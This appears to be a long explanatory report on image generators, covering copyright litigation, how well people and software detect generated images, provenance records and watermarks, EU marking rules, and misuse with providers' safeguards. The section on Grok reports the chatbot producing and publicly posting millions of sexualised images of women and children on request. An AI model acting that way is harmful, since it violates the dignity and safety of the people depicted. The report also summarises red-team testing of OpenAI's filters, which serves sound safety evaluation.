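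The JPEG comparison suits an image that the model has memorised, such as the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz, but not the training set as a whole. Anyone can open a JPEG and get its picture back, while for most training images there is no known prompt that does the same. The US Copyright Office's May 2025 report fits this evidence best, since it makes the answer depend on whether the model has memorised protected parts of the work in question.

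Nobody has settled how close the match must be. The Munich court asked whether people could recognise the lyrics, which is a looser test than the pixel distances researchers use. Where Stable Diffusion repeats only a layout, such as the same furniture under different art prints, a court would have to decide whether that layout was original enough to protect before considering whether the model had stored it.

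In the Andersen case, the artists first described Stable Diffusion as a collage tool and argued that every picture it makes is derived from their work. Judge Orrick dismissed most of that complaint in October 2023. The artists had conceded that a generated picture was unlikely to closely match any particular training image, and research on memorisation has found the same. In August 2024, Orrick let a revised complaint proceed. The new complaint quoted Stability AI's then chief executive as saying that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. The file is far too small for that claim to be literally true, but a judge has to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are correct. Evidence for and against those allegations will come from expert reports, the first of which are due on 8 December 2026.

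### Who is responsible for an infringing picture?

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed a few months later. The studios' complaints centre on characters such as Darth Vader, Bart Simpson, Superman and Batman. Midjourney argues that fair use allowed it to train on pictures of them. According to Sizov (2026), in *Midjourney*, the studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, has said that they only want to stop Midjourney copying their films and programmes, not to stop AI or close the company.

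Midjourney has also tried to show that the studios train AI on other people's work without a licence. A judge ordered them to disclose their own use of generative AI, but only where it led to pictures and videos for consumers. In July 2026 Midjourney asked for the rest, including any models the studios had built for internal work such as storyboards. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports on this filing. If the studios do train on unlicensed work, that would support Midjourney's claim that the practice is normal in the industry, but it would not by itself make the practice lawful.

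On 29 September 2026, a magistrate judge approved an arrangement requiring Midjourney to copy all the image and video data used for versions 4 to 8 into storage that the studios' lawyers control (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). The lawyers can now check whether a suspected film frame was in the training set and how many times, which outsiders could only guess from the generated pictures. Academic researchers have never had this access to a leading commercial generator.

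Another dispute is over who makes an infringing picture, since the user writes the prompt and the company's computers generate the image. A company can be liable for its own copying or for helping others to copy. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court narrowed the second kind of liability in a case about internet providers, and Midjourney cited the ruling when it asked the court hearing the studios' lawsuit to trim their claims. The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

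The Munich court held that OpenAI controlled the output when the prompts were simple, but that control could pass to a user who provoked the result. OpenAI had demonstrated such provocation with 13 riddles, including requests for another word for "breathless" and the answer to six times six, whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The judges found this very different from asking for the lyrics. By the same reasoning, a company would be responsible for a film frame that appears when a user types only "screencap", but perhaps not for one that takes a paragraph of exact instructions to produce.

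An adviser to the European Union's highest court has also suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. That case concerns news articles, but the reasoning could matter for image generators that look up photographs before making a picture. Arguing about what the model's weights contain would not help a company whose system had just retrieved the photograph.

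In England, Getty won one point about outputs, under trade mark law. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes drew the watermarks of Getty and its iStock library onto new pictures, because many training pictures carried the same watermark. The judge called her finding extremely limited in scope. But she held Stability AI, which supplied the model, liable rather than the users who typed the prompts, and she refused the company permission to appeal.

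### Who owns a generated picture?

In the United States, a picture made entirely by a machine has no copyright. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register one called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing a system he had built as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025. The court found that the Copyright Act is written throughout for human authors; for example, the length of protection is measured from the author's death. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, as Mills reports, which leaves the ruling in place.

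Thaler insisted that the machine was the only author, so the courts never had to decide how much a person must contribute. The Copyright Office addressed this question in a January 2025 report, concluding that prompts alone are not enough with current systems because they specify what to draw but don't control how the generator draws it. The Office compared retrying a prompt to rolling dice again. The artist Jason Allen had told the Office that he used at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning Midjourney picture. The Office had refused to register the picture unless he disclaimed the generated parts, and Allen sued.

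The way generators work largely supports the Copyright Office's position. The random starting noise determines much of what the prompt doesn't specify, and even a user who fixes the seed cannot predict what the picture will look like before generating it once. The argument is weaker where it relies on chance, because the law protects a photographer's lucky snapshot.

People can hold copyright in what they add themselves. If an artist uploads a drawing and it remains visible in the generated image, the artist's copyright covers that part. The US Copyright Office also protects the way a person selects, arranges or edits generated material. In 2023 it registered the text and layout of a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not its individual Midjourney pictures. In 2025 it registered an image whose maker had assembled it by regenerating chosen areas one after another. As generators get better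 at following detailed edits, more users will be able to claim this kind of protection. The Office has also accepted that more controllable systems could change its view that prompts alone don't make a user the author of an image.

Other countries treat generated images differently. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in a Stable Diffusion portrait of a young woman, because the user's choice of prompts and settings showed enough intellectual effort. Since 1988, British law has treated the person who made the arrangements for creating a computer-generated work as its author. It is unclear whether that would be the person who typed the prompt or the company that trained the model.

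## How realistic the images are and how they can be identified

A court may have to find out whether a generator made a picture before it can decide who owns it, and people often can no longer tell by looking. They do little better than guessing on everyday scenes from the best generators. Detection software often fails on pictures from generators that were missing from its training data. Companies have therefore started to mark pictures as they generate them, and European law has begun to require this.

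### How often people are right

In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements by 12,500 people who played a Microsoft quiz in early August 2024. Each game showed 15 pictures, drawn at random from 350 real photographs and about 700 generated images, most of them from DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6, Stable Diffusion and Amazon's Titan. Players were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes. The researchers deliberately included some generated pictures with obvious faults, so the results can't be used to rank the generators.

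How well people can tell generated images from real photographs depends heavily on the picture. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people correctly identified 76 per cent of generated images and 74 per cent of real photographs, but their accuracy on individual generated images ranged from 32 to 99 per cent.

Images from newer generators are harder to identify. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults identified images from early Midjourney models about 71 per cent of the time, and images from models released since 2025 54 per cent of the time.

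*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested how well people can tell real photographs from generated ones, using the kind of picture people send in to claim a refund. The study started with 200 real photographs of things such as cracked screens, spoiled food, dented cars and receipts. A language model described each photograph, including flaws such as poor lighting, and six generators made pictures from the descriptions. Then 136 people each judged ten real and ten generated pictures. Excluding the 5 per cent of answers that were "unsure", they were right 64.8 per cent of the time. They identified 93 per cent of the pictures from Qwen-Image-Plus, the easiest to detect, but only about half of those from GPT Image 1.5, FLUX.2 max and Nano Banana Pro.

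The researchers used one picture per prompt and did not choose any by hand, so selection does not explain why some generators' pictures were harder to identify as fake. The participants could not zoom in, which probably lowered their scores. But they knew that some of the pictures were fake, and people usually don't get that warning outside an experiment.

Results for faces were very different. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) showed 1,664 people 20 portraits each, which produced about 33,000 judgements. The generated portraits came from ChatGPT's GPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025. People were right 85.2 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell with each year of age, by about 0.6 percentage points on phones and about 0.2 on computers. A reanalysis of the same data, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated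 portraits* (2026), reports accuracy of 80.4 per cent for the ChatGPT portraits and 88.9 per cent for the Imagen 3 portraits.

Newer generators do not always make more convincing faces. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on five generators. Three were generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design in which a generator trains against a network that learns to distinguish its pictures from real ones. People judging one face at a time were right about 57 per cent of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a GAN from 2020, about 78 per cent when they came from ChatGPT's generator in the GPT-5 period, and about 89 per cent when they came from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

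Roca and colleagues suggest that this is because GANs that make faces were trained on amateur photographs, so their faces look like snapshots, while the better-known generators tend towards a studio finish that people have learned to recognise. Other results fit this explanation. Tan's prompts removed the finish by asking for the flaws of ordinary photographs. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 participants on carefully chosen Midjourney images and difficult real photographs, and they were right only 54 per cent of the time. The high scores on portraits therefore probably measure how well people know the default look, which a user can avoid by asking for a badly lit snapshot.

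### The old signs and why they are fading

Guides to spotting generated images usually list hands with too many fingers, unreadable lettering and shadows that point the wrong way, each of which has a different cause.

Generated hands can have the wrong number of fingers, partly because a hand in a full-length portrait covers only a few positions in the latent, the compressed version of the image that the model works on. The model also makes each region fit its neighbours without tracking the total, which is also why it can draw the wrong number of chairs when a prompt asks for four. Larger networks coordinate distant regions better, and some developers now penalise extra fingers during training.

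Early image generators often garbled lettering because their autoencoders damaged thin strokes and their text encoders passed on little information about how words are spelled. Both parts have improved, and short signs in generated photographs are now usually correct. Long or intricate text still goes wrong. In *GenOlympiad*, most of GPT-Image-2.5's attempts at the lettering prompts failed.

Shadows and reflections in a generated image may not match the rest of the scene. In a photograph, the position of the lights determines where shadows fall, and a mirror shows the room from another angle. A generator doesn't calculate either of these. It has learned what shadows and reflections usually look like, so it can produce a shadow that looks normal by itself but falls the wrong way for a lamp elsewhere in the picture. Training does little to correct this, because a few misplaced dark pixels add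 little to the squared error it minimizes.

Guo and colleagues counted visible faults in 100 faces from each generator. The table gives the share of pictures with each fault, for three of the five:

| Fault | StyleGAN2 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | ChatGPT (GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | 1–20% | None | None |
| Earrings that do not match (of pictures with earrings) | Over 50% | 20–50% | None |
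| Hair merging into skin | 20–50% | 20–50% | 1–20% |
| Unnatural lighting in the background | None | 1–20% | None |
| Skin too smooth | None | Over 50% | 1–20% |
| Overly simple background | 20–50% | Over 50% | 20–50% |
| Overly perfect, idealised look | None | Over 50% | Over 50% |

Most drawing errors were gone from the ChatGPT faces, but they still looked too polished. The counts are rough because a different person labelled each generator's pictures, although one researcher then reviewed them all. Portraits also rarely contain mirrors or several light sources, so the table provides little evidence about crowded scenes.

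A generated image can look flawless and still defy common sense. One generated picture in Tan's test showed burnt toast plated with freshly diced raw tomatoes. A participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt food that way, while all four AI models in the test classified it as real.

Training helps people identify generated images when it matches the generator. In Guo's study, a short video and five practice questions about faults in ChatGPT's images raised accuracy in judging single faces from 82 to 94 per cent. General training on faults from all five generators left accuracy at about 75 per cent, and with Stable Diffusion 3.5 it lowered accuracy from 88 to 81 per cent. Among the 342 people who came back five months later, accuracy had not dropped significantly.

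*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested a 30-minute lesson on 32 US government analysts. The lesson covered five kinds of sign that a picture is AI-generated: anatomy, style, objects that could not work, physics and cultural mistakes. Accuracy rose by 9 points from 72 per cent, mostly because the analysts mistook fewer real photographs for fakes. With so few people, the true gain could be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points. The pictures came from 2024 generators. In July 2026 an expert told CBS News (*Can you spot an AI image?*) that distorted fingers and unnatural eyes had largely disappeared, so a lesson based on them would now lead people to trust many fakes.

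### Realistic pictures of things that never happened

Realism describes how closely a picture resembles a photograph. A generator can draw a street with correct shadows, readable shop signs and convincing wet pavement even though every shop is invented. After a small earthquake in England in December 2025, somebody posted a generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. The real bridge was undamaged, but Network Rail stopped trains until inspectors had checked it, as Kamali and colleagues recount.

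The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows pictures that four generators, from DALL-E 2 to Nano Banana Pro, made from the same prompt. The prompt described a person in a university meeting room explaining a diagram of mitosis, the division of a cell. The later pictures look far more like photographs, but only someone who knows the biology can tell whether the diagram shows cell division correctly.

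People also mistake real photographs for generated ones. The most misjudged picture in the Microsoft quiz was a photograph of US troops in Afghanistan, with odd colours and helicopter blades frozen by a fast shutter. Only 12.6 per cent of players identified it as real.

### How researchers score realism

The usual automatic score is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It compares two collections of pictures, one real and one generated. A program runs every picture through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects, and keeps 2,048 numbers, called features, from one of its last layers. It then summarises each collection by the average μ of these features and by a table Σ of how they vary together. With r for real and g for generated, the distance is

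‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the table. With a single feature of average μ and standard deviation σ, this shrinks to

(μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

Suppose the feature measures graininess, and real photographs average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A generator whose pictures also average 0.5 but have a standard deviation of only 0.05 scores 0.0225. A generator whose pictures average 0.6 but vary as much as the photographs scores 0.01, which is better. FID therefore gets worse when a generator's pictures are too similar to each other, as well as when they have faults.

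FID describes a collection of images, so it cannot show whether one particular picture looks real. It also depends on the photographs chosen for comparison. Glossy portraits score badly against amateur snapshots, even if each portrait looks like a real magazine photograph. The Inception network used to calculate the score was trained to tell objects apart, so the score may miss errors such as a sixth finger, which do not change what the object is. FID also failed to detect copying in the CIFAR-10 experiments on memorisation.

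Researchers also measure realism by asking people to compare images blind. *TRIG* (2026) describes a typical test, in which participants see two pictures without knowing which system made them and choose the one with the more realistic surface texture, such as fur, skin or fabric, or declare a tie. Before the scored questions, they practise on examples, including some ties, with explanations that teach them to judge the texture and not the content. The pairs appear in a new random order in each session.

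Public rankings such as Image Arena ask people which picture they prefer, and they may prefer the less realistic one. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that good-looking faces distort both leaderboards and reward models. Developers who tune a generator to win such votes may be teaching it the idealised look that Guo and colleagues found in more than half of ChatGPT's faces.

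### What detection software learns

Most detectors are neural networks trained on pictures labeled as real or generated. Many of the differences they find are too faint to see. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* that the field has relied mainly on odd textures and noise patterns. Another method adds noise to a picture, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and measures how much the picture has changed. A smaller change suggests that the picture was generated, because diffusion models tend to restore generated pictures more accurately than photographs.

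Detectors can do very well on familiar material. Microsoft's own detector got more than 95 per cent of both real and generated images right, according to Roca and colleagues, who belong to the team that built it. Unfamiliar generators are much harder because each leaves different traces. Tan and colleagues gave their pictures to three published detectors and to four general AI models that accept images: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL. These are the shares of pictures that each group identified correctly:

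| Pictures | People | Four AI models, average | Best of the three detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% | 14.5% |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% | 10.5% |
| Nano Banana | 62.4% | 40.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% | 7.5% |
| FLUX.2 max | 51.0% | 19.8% | 4.0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 48.5% | 5.9% | 11.0% |
| Real photographs | 64.2% | 100% | At least 97.5% |

Another of the detectors caught none of the 1,200 generated pictures. All three date from 2020 to 2023, so the test shows how detectors perform when nobody updates them and reveals little about the best commercial products. The general models have probably improved too. In the 2026 reanalysis of the portrait data, the newest ones beat young adults at spotting generated faces, although the models' stated confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right.

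The benefit of combining several AI models was limited because they often made the same mistakes. All four missed the same 39 per cent of the generated pictures, compared with about 10 per cent if their errors had been independent. People made different mistakes from the models, so a person and a model together do better than either alone. On 15 per cent of the pictures, however, most people and most models were wrong.

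Kamali and colleagues note that compression, cropping and resizing all weaken the faint traces that detectors use, and social media platforms routinely do all three. People also become less confident. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants felt fairly or very certain about 52 per cent of original images but only 38 per cent of images that had been transmitted online.

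The pictures have also changed. Zhang and colleagues built a test from pictures made with GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, including receipts, documents, web pages and photographs in which the generator altered one small area. A forged total on a receipt has hardly any natural texture to examine, and most of the picture around it may be genuine. Their detector therefore has a second part that analyzes edges, ruled lines and the strokes of letters.

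### False alarms

A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time can still be wrong about most of the pictures it flags, if few of the pictures it checks are generated. Suppose a newspaper receives 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are generated. The detector flags 95 of those, but it also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 real ones, which is 495. If the editor rejects all 590 flagged pictures, about 84 per cent of those rejected will be genuine.

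The four AI models in Tan's test never mistook a real photograph for a fake. But each saw only 200, and a detector that wrongly flags 1.5 per cent of real photographs would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes in 200. The models also tended to call an image real unless there was strong evidence that it was fake, which explains both their perfect score on real photographs and why they missed so many fakes.

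People more often make the opposite error and take a real photograph for a generated one. In the same test, they rejected 36 per cent of the real photographs and 51 per cent of the real receipts. They mistook the creases, warping and uneven print of real thermal paper for faults of a generator. A customer with a genuine receipt could lose a refund this way. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, 70 per cent of the people who judged everyday scenes said they assumed a picture was generated when they could not decide, as did 89 per cent of those who judged more sensitive scenes. As suspicion spreads, it also becomes easier to dismiss an inconvenient real photograph as a fake.

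### Signed records

Inspecting a picture is an unreliable way to tell how it was made, so companies can record this information when they generate it. OpenAI's Images 2.5, released in September 2026, does so with C2PA metadata and a hidden SynthID watermark. OpenAI says its safeguards are partly a response to the model's greater realism, which could make deepfakes more convincing.

C2PA is a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. Software that follows it attaches a record to the image file. The record can include whether a generative model made the picture, which program was used, and what edits followed. It also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which changes if anybody alters the picture. The company that provides the software signs the record with a private key that only it holds.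 To check a picture, a viewer's software verifies the signature with the company's public certificate, recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. Some cameras sign their photographs in the same way, and an editing program can add a new signed record that refers to the old one.

The signature proves who signed the record and that the file has not changed since. It does not prove that the record's statements are true, so a reader still has to trust the signer.

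The provenance record is stored in the image file alongside the pixels, and a website that resizes or recompresses an upload may discard it. The viewer then loses the name of the signer, the tool used, the edit history and the means of checking for changes. Because the picture looks the same without the record, nobody can tell whether it ever had one. A valid record is therefore strong evidence of where a file came from, but almost nothing can be concluded from a missing one.

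### Hidden watermarks

A watermark is part of an image's pixels, so it can remain after a website discards the record of how the image was made. OpenAI uses SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind.

Software can add a simple watermark to a 512-by-512 picture by raising or lowering the brightness of each of its 262,144 pixels by 1, following a secret random pattern of +1s and −1s. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, and a change of one step is invisible. To read the mark, the software removes the picture's smooth variation, multiplies what remains at each pixel by the pattern's value there, and averages the results. The average is near 1 in a marked picture and near 0 in an unmarked one, where the products cancel out. If the remaining detail varies by about 20 brightness steps, the typical error of the average is 20/√262,144, or about 0.04, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. Half of the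 picture would still be enough if the software could line up the pattern with what was left.

SynthID uses two neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. One makes small changes to the pixels that suit the particular picture, and the other estimates whether such changes are present. The two are trained together. Training penalizes the first network for visible changes and both networks for detection errors, including errors on copies altered in ways common online. The resulting signal is spread over the whole picture and usually survives ordinary compression and cropping.

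Heavy changes weaken any watermark, and a determined person can defeat it. Reading the watermark also requires the second network, so the public depends on the company to offer a checking service. A watermark does not show how much of a picture was generated, because a real photograph with one generated object may carry the same mark as a fully generated picture.

The larger problem is that not all generated images carry these marks. Tan and colleagues point out that some commercial generators use neither system, and that people who run open-weight models on their own computers can leave the marks out. OpenAI writes that there is no single solution to provenance.

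### The European duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output as artificially generated or manipulated in a machine-readable form. The marking must be reliable and robust as far as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems that came on the market on or after that date, while older ones had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus granted the extension that summer. Midjourney made V8.2 its default in July, so it had the extra four months. Images 2.5 arrived in September and had no grace period if it counts as a new system instead of an update. Both dates have now passed, and a company that does not comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3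 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026).

Those who use the systems have a separate duty to label deepfakes, and to label generated text that they publish on matters of public interest. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the Omnibus kept the original date of 2 August for this duty, and that nobody has to label material generated before then.

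The European Commission published a code of practice on 10 June 2026 to show companies how to comply. According to Reed Smith, its first section covers marking and detection by providers, and its second covers labelling by users. The code is voluntary, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) by the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. But Slaughter and May explains that it separates measures signatories "will" take from those it encourages and those it only allows. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate. On 20 July the Commission added final guidelines, which national authorities will use to judge whether companies have complied.

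## Misuse and the safeguards against it

A watermark or label helps people judge whether a picture is real, but some generated pictures do harm even when everyone knows they are fake. Sexual images of real people made without their consent are the clearest example. People have also used generators to make child abuse imagery, false evidence for refund and expense claims, and fake political pictures. Companies that run generators on their own servers can check each request and each picture produced, and OpenAI has published figures on how often its checks work.

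### Sexual images of real people

Sexual deepfakes are older than today's generators. One of the largest forums for them hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to research cited in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). That forum has closed, but "nudification" websites now offer to undress the person in any photograph. The leading sites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, over six million of them from the European Union (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online*, 2026). Nobody knows how many pictures or victims those visits represent.

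Most of the known victims of sexualised deepfakes are women. *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, a campaign page by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, cites research that found such deepfakes of 147 European politicians, 138 of them women. In October 2026 the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told members that nudifier websites had targeted 60 of them, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026).

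Children are victims too. In a survey of 11 countries that UNICEF published in February 2026 with Interpol and the charity network ECPAT, at least 1.2 million children reported that somebody had turned pictures of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of abuse material in the United States, received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. The last jump is weak evidence of growing misuse of generators, because Bloomberg reported that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material in data it had gathered to train AI.

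### The Grok case

The largest known burst of sexualised images came from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X. In late December 2025 Grok gained a feature that altered photographs on request. Grok has a public account on X, so users could ask it to change photographs other people had posted, and it posted the results publicly. Users did not have to show that the person in the photograph had agreed. They asked Grok to undress women, and some asked it to undress children.

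Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted over 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine.

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and other New York Times journalists used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether these were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed a set of similar size, which may also have been random.

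| Estimate | Pictures examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, 81% of them women |

The results are closer than they seem. Multiplying AI Forensics' two percentages gives about 43 per cent for women in minimal clothing, close to the newspaper's 41. The Center's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. Scaled up to all the images, the estimates come to at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or about 3 million when men and children are included. Both totals are based on what the pictures showed, so they don't measure how many of the people shown were real or had agreed.

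The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated about 23,000 in total. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls all 23,000 child sexual abuse material. But the Center counted swimwear and underwear as sexual, so some of the images may not meet the legal definition of that term.

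The company reacted slowly. By 3 January Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*), but the pictures continued. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, which reduced the number of images but did not stop the abuse. The following week it announced that Grok's account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly stopped responding to requests for bikinis but still drew women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. These limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. In June 2026 Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

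Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February. Britain and the European Union opened longer investigations. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began its investigation on 12 January. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, it concluded on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, so it could investigate X, where people shared the pictures, but not the separate Grok service. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator narrowed the case to illegal content in October, after X fixed a fault that had let unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom has not yet made any findings against X.

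The EU's investigation, which began on 26 January, is also still pending. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), investigators want to know whether X did this for Grok, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform. Vergnolle found no assessment of Grok in any of X's three annual risk reports. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

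The US states of Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November 2026, alleging that Grok's safeguards were deliberately weak to attract users and that the company misled consumers about safety. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's reply that users broke its terms and worked hard to get round its safeguards, which it said it had tightened promptly. xAI had itself sued one such user in July. But the first wave of images, in early January, appeared publicly on the company's own account in reply to plain requests, so this defence fits later abuse better. xAI also reports suspected abuse material to the national center, but the center has said that over 90 per cent of these reports lack the information needed to act on them.

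### Faked receipts and damage

Some people use image generators to defraud businesses, making receipts for meals that never took place or photographs of broken products to claim refunds. AppZen, which makes software for checking expense claims, told the Financial Times in October 2025 that generated receipts made up about 14 per cent of the fraudulent documents it had found that September, compared with none a year earlier. The fraud-prevention company Forter estimated that doctored images in refund claims had risen by more than 15 per cent during 2025.

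Both companies sell protection against this fraud, and they can count only the fakes they notice. AppZen's figure also doesn't measure whether fraud has increased, because some people who once altered real receipts with editing software have probably switched to a generator. The better-supported concern is that staff can no longer reliably tell fakes from genuine evidence, as Tan's refund experiment suggested.

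### Political fakes

Evidence from the 2024 elections suggests that generated pictures, audio and video misled voters much less than many commentators had expected. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections and found that half were not meant to deceive. They judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the major elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London counted 27 viral cases across the British, French and European Parliament elections and found no sign that they had changed a result.

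In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had given a reason to expect this. They argued that false stories were already plentiful and easy to make, and that a small group of people who seek them out read most of them. If demand limits how many false stories people read, making them easier to produce changes little. People also share fakes without caring whether they are real. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, a Republican official who had posted a generated picture of a crying girl with a puppy said that its origin didn't matter, because it stood for real suffering.

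This is good evidence against a large, visible effect in 2024, but weaker evidence about elections now, because generators have become much more realistic. Counts of viral fakes also miss those that everyone took for photographs and most of what circulates in private messages, and they don't measure effects on votes. Providers' safeguards may explain part of the result. OpenAI said ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates in the month before the 2024 vote.

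A fake can do damage even if people believe it for only a few hours. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down American share prices, and the fake picture of a bridge in Lancaster stopped trains. Sexual deepfakes may be the more serious political harm for women in politics, because they can drive women out of public life without changing any voter's mind.

### The layers of a provider's safeguards

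OpenAI's first safeguard for its image models is software that removes explicit material, including any sexual content involving minors, from the training data. Such filters can miss material. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory confirmed that LAION-5B, the list of web pictures used to train Stable Diffusion, contained links to more than a thousand items of child abuse material. LAION withdrew the list and issued a cleaned version in 2024. Filtering can also remove too much. When OpenAI filtered sexual and violent pictures for DALL-E 2, captions containing the word "woman" became 14 per cent less frequent and those containing "man" only 6 per cent, so the company gave the remaining pictures different weights in training to compensate.

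Filtering also can't stop a model from combining harmless things, such as a politician and a prison cell. The other safeguards therefore work while people use the generator:

1. A language model reads the request and can refuse it before the generator runs.
2. A safety model, trained to reason about OpenAI's rules, checks the text and any uploaded picture. For Images 2.5 it also considers them together, because a holiday photograph and an instruction to change the clothes in it may each look harmless alone.
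3. The safety model examines the finished picture before the user sees it, and blocks it if it breaks the rules.

OpenAI tested these checks on Images 2.0 in April 2026 with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. To compare the checks fairly, the testers let the generator make the pictures and then asked which check would have stopped each one. An automated grader judged ten times whether each picture broke the rules. The thinking mode produced so few forbidden pictures that the testers ran the prompts again to get enough of them.

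| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures made | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

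In standard mode, the prompt check caught 60 pictures that the image check missed, and the image check caught 129 that the prompt check missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, about 20 pictures would have gotten past both checks. The actual number was 27, so some requests are hard for both.

Almost the same share of prompts ended in a forbidden picture with thinking mode as without it, although the checks caught 87.5 per cent of forbidden pictures in thinking mode and 96.1 per cent without it. The shares were similar because in thinking mode the model turned many of the requests into harmless pictures, which left the checks with fewer, probably harder, cases.

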